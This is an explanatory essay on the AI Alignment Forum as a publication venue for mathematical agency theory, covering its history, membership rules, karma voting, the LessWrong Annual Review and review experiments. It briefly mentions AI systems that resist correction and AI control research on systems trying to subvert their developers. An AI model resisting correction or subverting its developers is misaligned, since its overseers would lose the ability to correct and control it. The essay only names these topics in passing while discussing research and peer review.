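# The Alignment Forum as a publication venue for mathematical theories of agency

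## What is the Alignment Forum, and why is agency theory published there?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. The team behind LessWrong, a public discussion site, built the forum, opened it in October 2018, and still runs it. Members' posts appear immediately, anyone can read them, and criticism comes afterwards in the comments. Journals usually use peer review instead, in which an editor sends a manuscript to chosen experts before publication.

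One subject members discuss on the Alignment Forum is agency theory, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they form beliefs, goals and decisions. Its practitioners usually call it agent foundations. The field is small, and much of it exists only as forum posts, so anyone who wants to rely on a result needs to know how much checking a post gets.

### An example: when do two agents share a concept?

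*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of whatever concept another agent uses, a question typical of the field. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same things and make exactly the same predictions about them, but each explains the observations with their own hidden variables, or "latents". Their latents need not match even though their predictions do, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Yet people mostly manage to translate each other's concepts, and babies learn a word from a handful of examples.

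Wentworth and Lorell split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and require each agent's latent to account for everything the parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given the latent. They call this condition mediation. For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between rolls of it. Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that she could work it out from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. The die's bias is not redundant, since a single roll does not reveal it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes much closer to meeting both conditions, because it can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent once the temperature is fixed. A latent that meets both conditions is called a "natural latent".

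The exact case has a short proof. If Alice's latent is redundant, it equals some function $f_1(X_1)$ and also some function $f_2(X_2)$. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, which trivially accounts for whatever $X_1$ shares with $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. It must likewise be a function of $X_2$, so it is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates small errors in the conditions, which any use on real data would need.

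A competent referee could check the exact argument in a few minutes, but no proof decides whether "natural latent" is a good definition of a shared concept. The agency theorist Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, contrasts the work with science and mathematics. Scientists look for a theory that explains an observed phenomenon and test it on new observations. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Agency theorists also prove theorems, but about definitions that they hope will fit minds and machines, so a reviewer has to judge the fit as well as the proof.

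### From an email list to the Forum

The Alignment Forum began under another name. Before 2015, many of the people working on mathematical theories of agency wrote to a closed email group on decision theory or posted on LessWrong. Outsiders could not join the email group, and LessWrong put off academics, who wondered why decision theory shared a site with cryonics and Harry Potter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers did much of the early work, helped build a separate site.

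Benja Fallenstein's opening post there, *Welcome!*, gives probably the best single explanation of why agency theory ended up on a forum. MIRI had results that it had not written up because it was hard to motivate each one and supply enough context for it to stand alone as a technical report, though the mathematics itself was not the obstacle. Readers who already knew the background assumptions did not need that much motivation and context. However, a text written for people who share the author's assumptions is hard for anyone else to referee.

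MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced the forum's public launch on 18 March 2015. In *Welcome, new contributors!*, Patrick LaVictoire wrote that the site was for work on how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision, how it should reason about mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, whether it can trust a modified version of itself, and how to build a machine that will not resist correction. He ruled out general machine learning, general mathematical logic and "non-technical philosophizing", unless a post applied them directly to one of the forum's problems.

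Three years later, the site was hard to maintain and even harder for newcomers to join. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (July 2018), Raymond Arnold gave both as reasons for replacing it. He added that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment, and that its researchers should be talking to people working on the others. The new forum ran on LessWrong's software and opened fully on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka said that his team had imported the old forum's contents and would close it.

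Agency theory remained prominent despite the wider scope. The first post the team released on launch day began *Embedded Agency*, a sequence (a series of posts meant to be read in order) by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. When the team asked people invited to the beta what they wanted to read, the 34 who answered rated new theoretical research highest, at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for machine-learning research.

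According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, the founders' first priority was to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned AI, and they thought an online hub for researchers was the best way to help at the margin. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could now offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. This is a large claim, which can be checked against the Forum's record.

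One could describe the Forum as a filtered view of LessWrong, since the two sites share a database and user accounts. Every Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment, but a LessWrong post or comment reaches the Forum only if a Forum member or administrator promotes it. Each site keeps its own karma, the score that readers' votes produce. A proof posted on the Forum therefore reaches both a few dozen specialists and a much larger public with mixed training.

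### Is it the main venue?

The Alignment Forum is not the main publication venue for AI safety as a whole. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of that work appears at the large machine-learning conferences.

The evidence in the Forum's favour is older. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected and analysed existing alignment research, which researchers share across several media, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports a survey from the same year in which about half of the respondents named the Forum as their primary platform for sharing research. The survey is now four years old, and because it covers safety research in general, it doesn't show how much agency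 theory appeared there.

Newer counts do not settle the matter, because their results depend largely on how the material was gathered. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers and followed citations to about 3,000, a method it admits leaves blog posts underrepresented. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gave more weight to forum posts. According to its *Methodology*, it scanned every Alignment Forum post from a twelve-month period. From arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers without peer review, it took those with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus the work of about 120 known researchers. It could easily have missed a university logician who wrote about self-referential agents without using those words.

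Despite that bias, their list is the best recent sample. The Shallow Review's *Theory* page lists 10 outputs under agent foundations and 4 under "tiling agents", which concerns agents that modify themselves without losing their goals. It lists another 10 under natural abstractions, the programme that natural latents belong to, and 6 under the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. That makes 30, in a review with roughly 800 links. They include Altair's post and others under their authors' forum names, as well as Wentworth and Lorell's paper and several other papers.

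*Natural Latents* is on arXiv, but Wentworth and Lorell give the addresses of their LessWrong profiles where a university's name would normally appear. In August 2025, Cole Wyeth and three co-authors put a paper on arXiv that extended an earlier paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which asks how several agents can hold consistent models of one another when each model must include the others' models. Wyeth then announced it on the Forum in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*. He called it in effect a journal version of the earlier paper, except that no journal had published it yet, "because peer review is slow". In 2014, Fallenstein had planned the reverse order, with posts first and reports later, if at all.

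*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) says that abstract and long-term alignment research has no good home in academic journals, and that much of it still happens on the Forum, on LessWrong or in private. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, wrote this while recruiting authors for a new venue, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the cases above fit their account. For independent researchers, it is about right to call the Forum the "main venue" if that means the place where they first explain an idea and other specialists first argue with it. The term is too strong if it means that all the finished theorems are there, since many are on arXiv.

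### Five tasks of peer review

Whether a forum can do the work of peer review depends on the task, because a venue can do one task well and fail at another. The five tasks considered here come from two accounts. The ILIAD organisers described what an ideal journal and an ideal forum each do, and Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned journal for the field, cover some of the same ground in *An Alignment Journal*.

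The most basic task is checking correctness. Somebody has to read the proof line by line and, in agency theory, ask whether the definitions capture what the author says they do. A journal obliges at least one person to read a manuscript that might otherwise only be skimmed. A forum depends on whoever is interested, which may bring more readers, and better-matched ones, or none at all. One of the first commenters on *Welcome!* warned that mathematical discussion lacks the quick back-and-forth of ordinary forums, and told authors not to lose heart if no one seemed to be reading. An absence of comments under a proof is therefore hard to interpret, because readers may have found nothing wrong or may not have read far enough to check.

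Reviewers also improve the text by asking for clearer explanations and making the author compare the result with existing literature. That comparison matters here because academics often complain that alignment researchers duplicate existing work, a complaint the *Proceedings of ILIAD* organisers acknowledge with some sympathy. Forum comments can do the same job within hours, and the author can revise the post the same day. The forum's editing tools have been a weakness. During the 2018 beta, a contributor who wrote heavily in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, found that copied equations stayed linked without any visible sign, so editing one changed the other. This bothered the contributor partly because parts of these essays were meant to go into papers.

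Journals also help researchers decide what to spend their limited time on by selecting papers. The Forum uses votes and staff choices instead. It needed a way to direct attention from the start. Around the time the beta opened, participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posted them all together, and readers complained that they could not digest so much at once. Riedel and MacKinlay worry that on forums and preprint servers attention follows trends and hype, so some work gets no review at all.

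Journals also certify results for outsiders, such as hiring committees and researchers in neighbouring fields, who rely on the journal's name instead of reading the proof. Riedel and MacKinlay say that forums gain their speed at the expense of "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". For example, the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes LessWrong and the Forum as "central platforms" for certain communities, but excludes both because it uses peer review as its standard of quality. A theorem published only as a post would therefore have been left out, however many specialists had checked it.

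The remaining task is to keep a stable record, so that a reader ten years on can find the version that somebody cited and see what has changed since. Posts are easy to edit, which helps authors fix mistakes but makes posts harder to cite reliably. Authors can disclose their corrections, as Wyeth did when he added an erratum to his post saying that the proof of Theorem 45 should not include the words "with O-access". The record also has to remain available when a website is replaced. In 2018, Habryka and MIRI arranged for old addresses from the Agent Foundations Forum to forward to the new site, so that a link from 2015 would still lead to its proof. This depended on the people running the two sites, since no archive or publisher was obliged to do it.

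## Who may post, and how do votes and staff decide what gets read?

Suppose a mathematician has proved a new theorem about natural latents and wants agency theorists to read it. She has a LessWrong account but is not a member of the Alignment Forum. She writes up the proof in LessWrong's editor and shares the draft with two colleagues through a link that lets them comment. If one of them finds a gap, she can fix it before she posts the proof. This may be the most careful reading the proof ever gets, but she chooses the readers, and she doesn't have to say in the post what they checked.

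LessWrong holds a newcomer's first post until an administrator approves it. Later posts normally appear as soon as the author publishes them. Getting a post onto the Alignment Forum takes another step.

### Members, promotion and the queue

The AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in August 2021. The mathematician is not a member, so she can either wait for a member or administrator to promote her post from LessWrong or submit it to the Forum's queue. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong, where people can criticise it whatever the administrators decide.

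Neither route requires anyone to check the proof. Administrators judge whether a post is a good fit for the Forum, partly by the reaction to it on LessWrong. They will probably promote a post that several Forum members are already discussing. A correct proof lacks that evidence in its favor if no member has found time to read it. One commenter under the FAQ accepted this drawback, writing that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the Forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

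Once someone promotes her post, the mathematician can reply to its comments on the Forum, but she does not become a member. Members can promote other people's work, so the team reserves membership for people it trusts to choose well. Under the FAQ's test, several existing members should be excited about a person's work; working on alignment professionally is not enough.

A few months earlier, this was much harder to find out. In spring 2021, a doctoral student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied three times and never received a reply. About six months after the first application, the student learned from a co-author, Owen Shen, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them. Shen was already a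 member and posted their joint review of 70 papers, but the student could not reply to Forum comments on it. A moderator then turned down the student's application.

The student wanted the team to publish its standards and to give authors some recourse when nobody promoted their work. The student thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Forum. Academics might also be reluctant to post on a rationality site in the hope that someone would move their work to an AI safety site.

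An administrator apologised and explained that the team did not answer applications but used them to inform its next round of invitations, and that the trouble with replying to comments was a bug that affected co-authors. The administrator conceded less on the main point, saying that members were more like curators than authors and that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum because the discussion on such sites was so poor. The link with LessWrong also brought in enough readers to keep the Forum going, whereas earlier alignment forums had usually failed.

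The administrator also argued against a submission queue, saying that queues take up moderators' time and leave authors waiting days without a response. The team introduced one that August anyway, but avoided the wait by publishing each submission on LessWrong in the meantime. The new FAQ also stated the bar for membership, but didn't include the acceptance rate or the examples of a sufficient record that the student had suggested.

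Later in the exchange, the administrator admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. That work got into computer-science journals more easily than agent foundations did, so the administrator missed much of it. Agency theorists probably had an advantage, since the people deciding on membership were more likely to know their work, but a logician who had published only in journals would have been closer to the student's position.

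### Proofs written with AI

Under the policy that LessWrong adopted in 2026, authors must put AI output in a marked block that names the model or in a labelled, collapsible section. AI output includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors need not mark light edits, code, or text they wrote themselves about facts and arguments, such as a proof, that they developed with a model's help. Software scans each post for unmarked AI text and automatically rejects posts that score too high, even from established users.

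The policy does not mention proofs, but how it applies to them is fairly clear. If a model finds the key lemma and the mathematician writes out the argument in her own words, she needs no label. If she pastes in the model's write-up, it belongs in a block even after she has corrected it. A formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, counts as code. The label therefore shows readers who wrote the sentences, but not who found the argument or whether anyone checked it.

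The staff set this limit because they regard a post as its author's testimony. An author should be able to explain why she is so confident of a claim, and she may not be able to if a model chose the words. Readers who skip steps in a proof rely on the author to have understood them, even though a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. A 2025 LessWrong policy addressed this by telling authors to leave out anything they could not verify, had not verified or did not understand, but the 2026 rules do not repeat that instruction.

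One commenter on the new rules was more concerned about models supplying facts than wording, and proposed a flag for AI-produced facts that the author had not independently verified. Another replied that using such facts was ordinary bad research, no different from trusting a poor source. The first commenter has the better case for proofs, because an author can honestly believe she has checked an argument when she has only found it plausible. A participant who helped explain the policy reported that even high-karma users too often misjudged whether they really stood behind text a model had helped write, so authors' assurances are not fully reliable either.

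The 2025 policy's section on AI agents remains in force. An agent that finds a proof normally cannot publish it alone. A person must put substantial thought and time into the post and vouch for the result, and the primary author must be an existing human account. The one exception is when an agent has little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

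### How much a vote counts

Once the post is up, readers vote on it. LessWrong asks them to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. An ordinary vote takes one click, and a strong vote takes a longer press. The weight of each depends on the voter's own karma, which is the sum of the karma on everything that person has posted. jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*, a page on the site's wiki last updated in April 2024, gives these weights:

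| Voter's karma (at least) | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Between 100 and 50,000 karma, a user needs two to two and a half times as much karma for each extra point of strong-vote strength. Ordinary votes are nearly equal in strength, so most of the inequality in voting power comes from strong votes.

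Suppose three users with 30,000 karma each strongly upvote the mathematician's post, which gives it 30 points. Twenty newcomers with less than 10 karma each then downvote it, which removes 20 points because their ordinary and strong votes both count for one point. The post ends up at +10, although 20 of its 23 voters downvoted it. If the three experienced users had cast ordinary upvotes, it would have ended up at −14.

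Users with more karma cast stronger votes, and they earn karma when readers like what they write, on any subject. A user who earned 30,000 points with essays on psychology therefore casts the same ten-point vote on a theorem as a user who earned them with theorems. The weighting may still help with proofs, because experienced users are more likely to have followed the argument.

*Revisiting the karma system* raises a different objection about the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. The people with the most karma there tend to be the most active, and probably the most committed to the group's beliefs, so the extra weight encourages groupthink. The post adds that comments attract less interest than posts, so one or two strong votes have more effect on them. One high-karma user's vote could therefore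 determine whether readers notice a comment that reports an error in a proof.

The Forum's separate score removes part of the problem. According to a reply under the AI Alignment Forum's 2018 launch announcement, even non-members can start to earn Forum karma and vote with it once one of their posts or comments has been promoted. These users' votes change both the Forum score and the LessWrong score, while other people's votes change only the LessWrong score. The psychology essayist with nothing on the Forum therefore has no influence on the Forum score. A specialist in neural networks may well have some, and may know no more about the mathematics than the essayist does.

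Comments also have a separate agreement vote, which LessWrong was still treating as an experiment in July 2022. Readers can upvote a comment and still mark that they disagree with it. If someone comments that a lemma in a post fails, other readers can vote to agree. Posts have no agreement vote, so readers cannot use one to record whether they think a post's theorem is true.

### The front page and curation

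Votes also affect how long a post stays in view. LessWrong's list of latest posts balances karma against age, so a post needs early votes to stay near the top. This suits essays better than proofs, because someone who spends a week checking a proof will probably vote after most of the audience has moved on.

Staff can bring a post to a much larger audience by curating it. Each week LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important. A star marks these posts on the site, and the team emails them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically over half of the subscribers open the email. A curator may add a notice with thoughts and caveats, which is more informative than a score. But the criteria emphasize good exposition and don't require a specialist to check the post, so a clear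 introduction to natural latents probably has a better chance than a long proof about them.

Staff can also curate a post with serious technical errors. In the discussion of the 2026 AI rules on LessWrong, a commenter asked why a post about solar storms, researched with AI help, was still curated. A supporter of the decision replied that people had talked themselves into thinking the post was full of major errors. Another commenter then noted that Jeffrey Heninger had shown the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The supporter had not seen this report and, after reading it, tentatively thought that the main thesis still held, but that the post had more errors than was acceptable and that curating it had perhaps been a mistake.

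### What a score reveals about a proof

Suppose the mathematician's post reaches 60 points. Some voters may have checked every line, while others may have upvoted it because the theorem would be important if true, the introduction was clear, or they trust her. All of them used the button as LessWrong asks, and the total does not distinguish between them. Readers once gave 127 points to a proof that turned out to be flawed. The total also depends on how many people saw the post, and a low score may only mean that few people could follow the argument. A comment from one reader who had checked the proof as far as the fourth lemma would be more useful than another 60 points.

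The AI Alignment Forum's FAQ equates "distributed rating of quality" with peer review. Votes can at most help select which proofs get read, and they may favour the wrong ones. *Karma Police*, an analysis of the EA Forum, starts from the theory that most voters are not experts on any given topic, so the most upvoted posts are those a typical user can understand and test. Specific criticisms that are valuable but hard to verify would then score too low. Most proofs in agency theory are also specific and hard to verify.

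The analysis also considers the defence that karma may measure popularity and should, because it is meant to direct people to posts they will benefit from, and a random visitor benefits more from an accessible post than a technical one. That is reasonable for a general discussion site, but less reassuring to a specialist who uses karma to decide which theorem to rely on.

*Karma Police* compared karma with later opinion using the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored old posts from −9 to +9. The author took the top 150 posts in the review and the top 371 by karma, after adjusting karma for the smaller number of voters in the site's early years. The correlation between a post's two ranks was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

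The method makes that number hard to trust, and the author called the work "mediocre" and invited others to improve it. More than half of the review's posts were missing from the karma list, and the author gave them all the same arbitrary karma rank of 1,000. A different choice could have changed the correlation. The sample also omits posts that had high karma but did badly in the review, which are the cases that would show where karma misleads. The author seems to have collected the karma about six months after the review, so some of the votes may have been cast during or after the judgment they were supposed to predict. People were also more likely to have read popular posts, and were unlikely to vote in the review for posts they hadn't read.

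The figure is for the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs. According to CEA's *EA Forum Update*, the EA Forum and LessWrong used exactly the same code until recently, with different settings and development teams. Similar software does not give them similar readers or subjects, and the EA Forum's review was mostly not about theorems. A comparable test for LessWrong would compare each post's karma just before its Annual Review with its place in the final vote, and would analyse mathematical posts separately. A high correlation would show that karma predicts what readers later value, but not that it predicts correctness. To test that, somebody would have to check a sample of proofs with high and low karma line by line.

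## Does the Annual Review work as delayed peer review?

Karma mostly records what readers thought of a post in its first days. Every winter, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous calendar year that still seem valuable. The LessWrong team describes this Annual Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process".

The team delays the review so that excitement about a post can fade and people have time to find its flaws. A journal referee has only the manuscript, but by the time the Annual Review starts, other researchers may have tried to use a theorem and found that its definition fits nothing they care about, or that one of its lemmas fails.

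In *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the round that began in December 2025, a member of the team justified the review more bluntly, arguing that every serious field needs something to stop its members from overrating their own work. Mathematicians can validate a proof formally, and many physicists can run experiments that plainly refute a theory, but most writing on LessWrong allows neither. The team member therefore wanted users to return to the posts that had excited them and see whether those posts still made sense, especially the ones whose ideas had spread.

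For agency theory, the delay helps reviewers judge definitions more than proofs. It is much easier to tell whether "natural latent" is a useful definition after people have spent two years trying to use it.

### From nomination to the final vote

Suppose the mathematician posted her theorem in March 2024. It would have come up for review in December 2025, when it was 21 months old. A post from early January 2024 would have been nearly two years old by then, and one from the last week of December 2024 about 11 months old.

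The Annual Review begins with two weeks of preliminary voting. The team replaced written nominations with this quick vote because the number of posts grew from about 1,500 in the first round to about 4,250 in the round for 2021. If two people vote for a post, it moves on to a four-week discussion phase, when anyone can review it. Posts with at least one review go to the final vote, which lasts another two weeks.

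Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10 and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. These amounts fit the formula $n(n+1)/2$, so each extra unit of strength uses one point more than the unit before it. With 45 points, a voter could give nine units to one post or one unit each to 45 posts. If a voter uses more than 500 points, the system scales all of that person's votes down in proportion.

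The team then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, which depends on karma. A vote of strength 9 uses 45 points for either voter, but it counts for 90 if the voter has 30,000 karma and 27 if the voter has 100.

The highest-ranked posts go on a page called Best of LessWrong, although the moderators reserve some right to overrule the vote. The team made books from the first three rounds and has since given winning posts their own artwork. Whenever the site features a post, it also shows reviews of that post with at least 10 karma, including critical ones. For example, the winners' page shows John Wentworth's objection beside a post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their developers. That post was a leading candidate in the round for 2023.

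All seven rounds so far began between 21 November and 5 December, and the team published the results between 24 January and 7 February. On that schedule, the review of 2025 posts is due to begin in early December 2026. Altair's essay on agent foundations and Wyeth's announcement of his paper on reflective oracles are both from 2025, so they would be eligible.

### How many people take part

LessWrong's users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. According to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, 671 of them received a nomination, 196 received at least one review and finished with a positive vote total, and 50 made the winners' page. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote six of those 50, including the first-place post.

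Ninety-four people wrote reviews, and 363 voted. Only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes, so the other 228 voted on at most five posts. Even five votes of strength 9 use only 225 points, so most voters left more than half of their 500 points unused. A commenter under the announcement had argued that 500 points was far too many and that only very active users could use them all, which would give those users more power. The turnout suggests that the commenter was right.

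Turnout matters more for a mathematical post than for a popular essay. If only a few of the 363 voters had read a post's theorem, the post's rank would depend on how strongly they felt about it and how much karma they had. A journal editor also relies on a few people, but she chooses them because they know the subject and can look for someone else if they decline. Nobody assigns reviewers in the Annual Review. The team instead appeals to users' sense of civic duty. In one recent round, it asked them to spend about half an hour on nominations and write five reviews, two of them short.

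### What the reviewers judge

The team advises reviewers to tell voters something they don't already know. Calling a post great or overrated doesn't help much. It is more useful for a reviewer to say that they sent the post to seven people, who then understood a particular idea, or to explain how the post changed their plans or what misunderstandings it caused. This is good advice for finding out whether a definition has been useful, which a referee couldn't learn from a new manuscript, but a reviewer could follow it without reading any proofs.

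Recent reviews on LessWrong vary a good deal. One reviewer wrote that a discussion of how soon advanced AI would arrive had held up well, and explained how far their forecast had since moved towards one participant's. Another called a post a neat progress update that newer posts had largely made obsolete. Both reviewers were judging whether the post still mattered. Authors also review their own work, and one explained how their argument generalised an earlier one by Carlsmith.

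A reviewer of a post about democracy came closer to refereeing. The post described a system in which each major faction can in effect veto new laws, as a way to stop a majority from tyrannising everyone else. The reviewer objected that this was neither the only method nor the most common one, and gave the United Kingdom as a counterexample. A reader might refute a false theorem in the same way, but this objection required only some knowledge of British politics, whereas following a proof can take a week.

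Even a careful review may have little effect on the result. The final ballot makes voters at least skim a post's reviews before they settle on a vote. But the team member who announced the results for 2024 said that not many reviews had influenced their own vote, though at least one by Zack Davis, the reviewer other users disagreed with most, had done so.

In the same announcement, the team member praised Vanessa Kosoy for "holding down the fort" as a reviewer and called her worldview coherent and opinionated. Kosoy started the learning-theoretic agenda, and she reviews different kinds of posts from most other reviewers. Her own research makes her one of the people best placed to review agency theory, because she can judge whether somebody else's definition of an agent would be useful in a neighbouring research programme. That judgement is probably the most valuable thing a late review of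 such work can contain. But if mathematical posts depend on one or two such people, a good theorem could miss the final vote because they were too busy that year to write the one review it needed.

The Annual Review has also given an author a reason to rewrite a mathematical post. In 2019, Alex Turner published *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, which used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step, to study when agents with different goals would all tend to seek power. He posted a rewritten version for the review on 23 December 2020, three weeks before the final voting began. A few days later, Raymond Arnold suggested that reviewers ask how a post should be improved to meet the standard. Journals do much the same when they ask an author to revise and resubmit, but a journal editor can refuse to publish until the author has answered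 the referees, whereas Turner's original post had already been public for about a year when he rewrote it.

Like karma, a vote in the Annual Review does not show whether the voter believes a theorem. During the same round, a user posted polls in which readers could rate their confidence in each of 26 claims from 2019 posts. Such polls would suit theorems better, if voters could say they hadn't checked.

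The Annual Review is reasonably good at selecting work, as a journal does, and has the advantage of hindsight. It does not include a referee's line-by-line checking, because a post can win without anyone checking it.

### Why a critic might stay silent

The rule that a post needs one review to reach the final vote can give readers a reason not to report errors. Suppose the post with the mathematician's theorem has two nominations and no reviews, and a reader knows that the fourth lemma is false. The post will probably drop out if the reader stays silent, but a review explaining the error would qualify it for the vote.

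A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* pointed out this problem and proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it would not count towards qualification. Under the existing rules, a critic's best tactic is to wait until somebody else writes a favourable review, and the commenter thought few people would bother. Someone replied that any new review also returns the post to the front page, where people who liked it are more likely to see it and vote for it.

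A reader who finds an error in a proof should still report it in an ordinary comment, which would warn later readers without qualifying the post. The incentive does more to discourage criticism that a reader would write up only for the Annual Review, such as a long explanation of why a definition turned out to be unhelpful.

Another commenter objected that the process looks for good posts when it should look for bad ones. They proposed an "anti-review" of posts that many people had loved but turned out to be false or badly confused, though they admitted that its social dynamics would be even worse. Someone replied that anyone who wanted such a list could compare the posts with the most karma to the results of the review.

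That comparison would show which posts had fallen out of favour, but not why. A popular proof might be missing from the results because someone found a mistake in it, because a later paper replaced it, or because nobody who remembered it voted that December. A reader deciding whether to rely on the theorem needs to know which of these happened.

### The 2021 experiment

Some alignment researchers had already tried to review Forum posts much sooner and more thoroughly. In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to review posts together to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like.

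One reader asked whether the authors had agreed to public reviews, because academic reviews are usually private and the prospect of a public one might discourage people from writing. One of the organisers replied that peer review should not be private and that anyone who publishes on an open forum would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that authors should probably be told beforehand. Someone with several physics publications doubted that journals gave deep feedback, saying that the only useful comment they had ever received from a referee pointed out a typo in an equation and the rest was gatekeeping.

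One of the posts they reviewed was *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which is about what people could do with a trillion times more computing power. Its subject is forecasting rather than agency theory, but two sets of reviewers examined it, so it shows how much reviews of the same work can differ. Arnold quoted both sets in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (January 2023).

A reviewer in the Annual Review called the question important and credited the post for raising it, but wrote that its examples were "too fun for their own good". The reviewer wanted to know what the extra computation would achieve, such as which abilities a system would gain from 50,000 steps instead of 1,600. The reviewer was mainly judging how useful the post was and suggesting how to write a better one.

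Shimi and colleagues had challenged a premise, objecting that none of the candidate hardware they examined seemed likely to come close to supplying so much computing power. They argued that reaching the target would take many breakthroughs, which contradicted the author's position that existing ideas only needed scaling up.

The author replied that it didn't matter whether anyone ever built such hardware. Arnold's *Highlights and Prizes* records that the author conceded the post had not explained this in enough detail, because it relied on readers knowing a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The author wrote more on the point after talking to Shimi. The review may not have found a real error, but it showed that three careful readers could misunderstand what the argument depended on. Referees often help authors in this way, and this help came in the same year as the post.

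The experiment did not become a permanent service. When Arnold quoted its review almost two years later, the Forum's team was still asking researchers how a proper alignment review should work.

### A separate review for alignment?

The team had asked researchers that question two weeks earlier, in *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* (January 2023). Many people in the field had told the team they wanted more reviewing. The team member who wrote the post was reluctant to set up anything official, partly for lack of time and partly because alignment researchers did not yet share enough basic assumptions to agree on standards of quality. The post proposed using the Annual Review as a "test bed and bandaid" and asked researchers to review alignment posts from 2021.

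The round included 88 nominated alignment posts. The team wanted fairly deep reviews of the ten that Forum voters had ranked highest, because people would keep reading them for years and might base new research on them. The leading posts included a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, and a story about how it might fail. Neither has a proof to check, so a deep review of either would have to focus on the argument.

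Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had written a newsletter summarising alignment papers, had often complained that alignment work was confused or lacked arguments for its claims. But he expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a piece of research was worth doing, and would have found comments on the details more useful.

Another commenter suggested dividing each review into two parts, one judging how important the work was and the other examining its details, such as flaws in the method. The commenter's impression was that academic reviewers usually do both, whereas discussions on LessWrong and the Forum contain plenty about importance but not much about details.

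Shah thought that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on the details and usually judge importance quickly, by checking that the paper addresses a problem the field already cares about and does not repeat earlier work. He predicted that an Annual Review extended to the Forum would evaluate details badly, because existing comments did, and because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Nobody in the discussion had counted comments to test this, but Shah had direct experience, having written several technical reviews on the two sites in the previous six months.

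Shah argued more broadly that reviewers could fix these problems only if they reasoned better than the authors did. Someone replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes, and Shah accepted the correction, though he still did not expect them to catch much. The reply is especially convincing for mathematics, because a reader who could never have discovered a theorem may still notice that a step in its proof does not follow.

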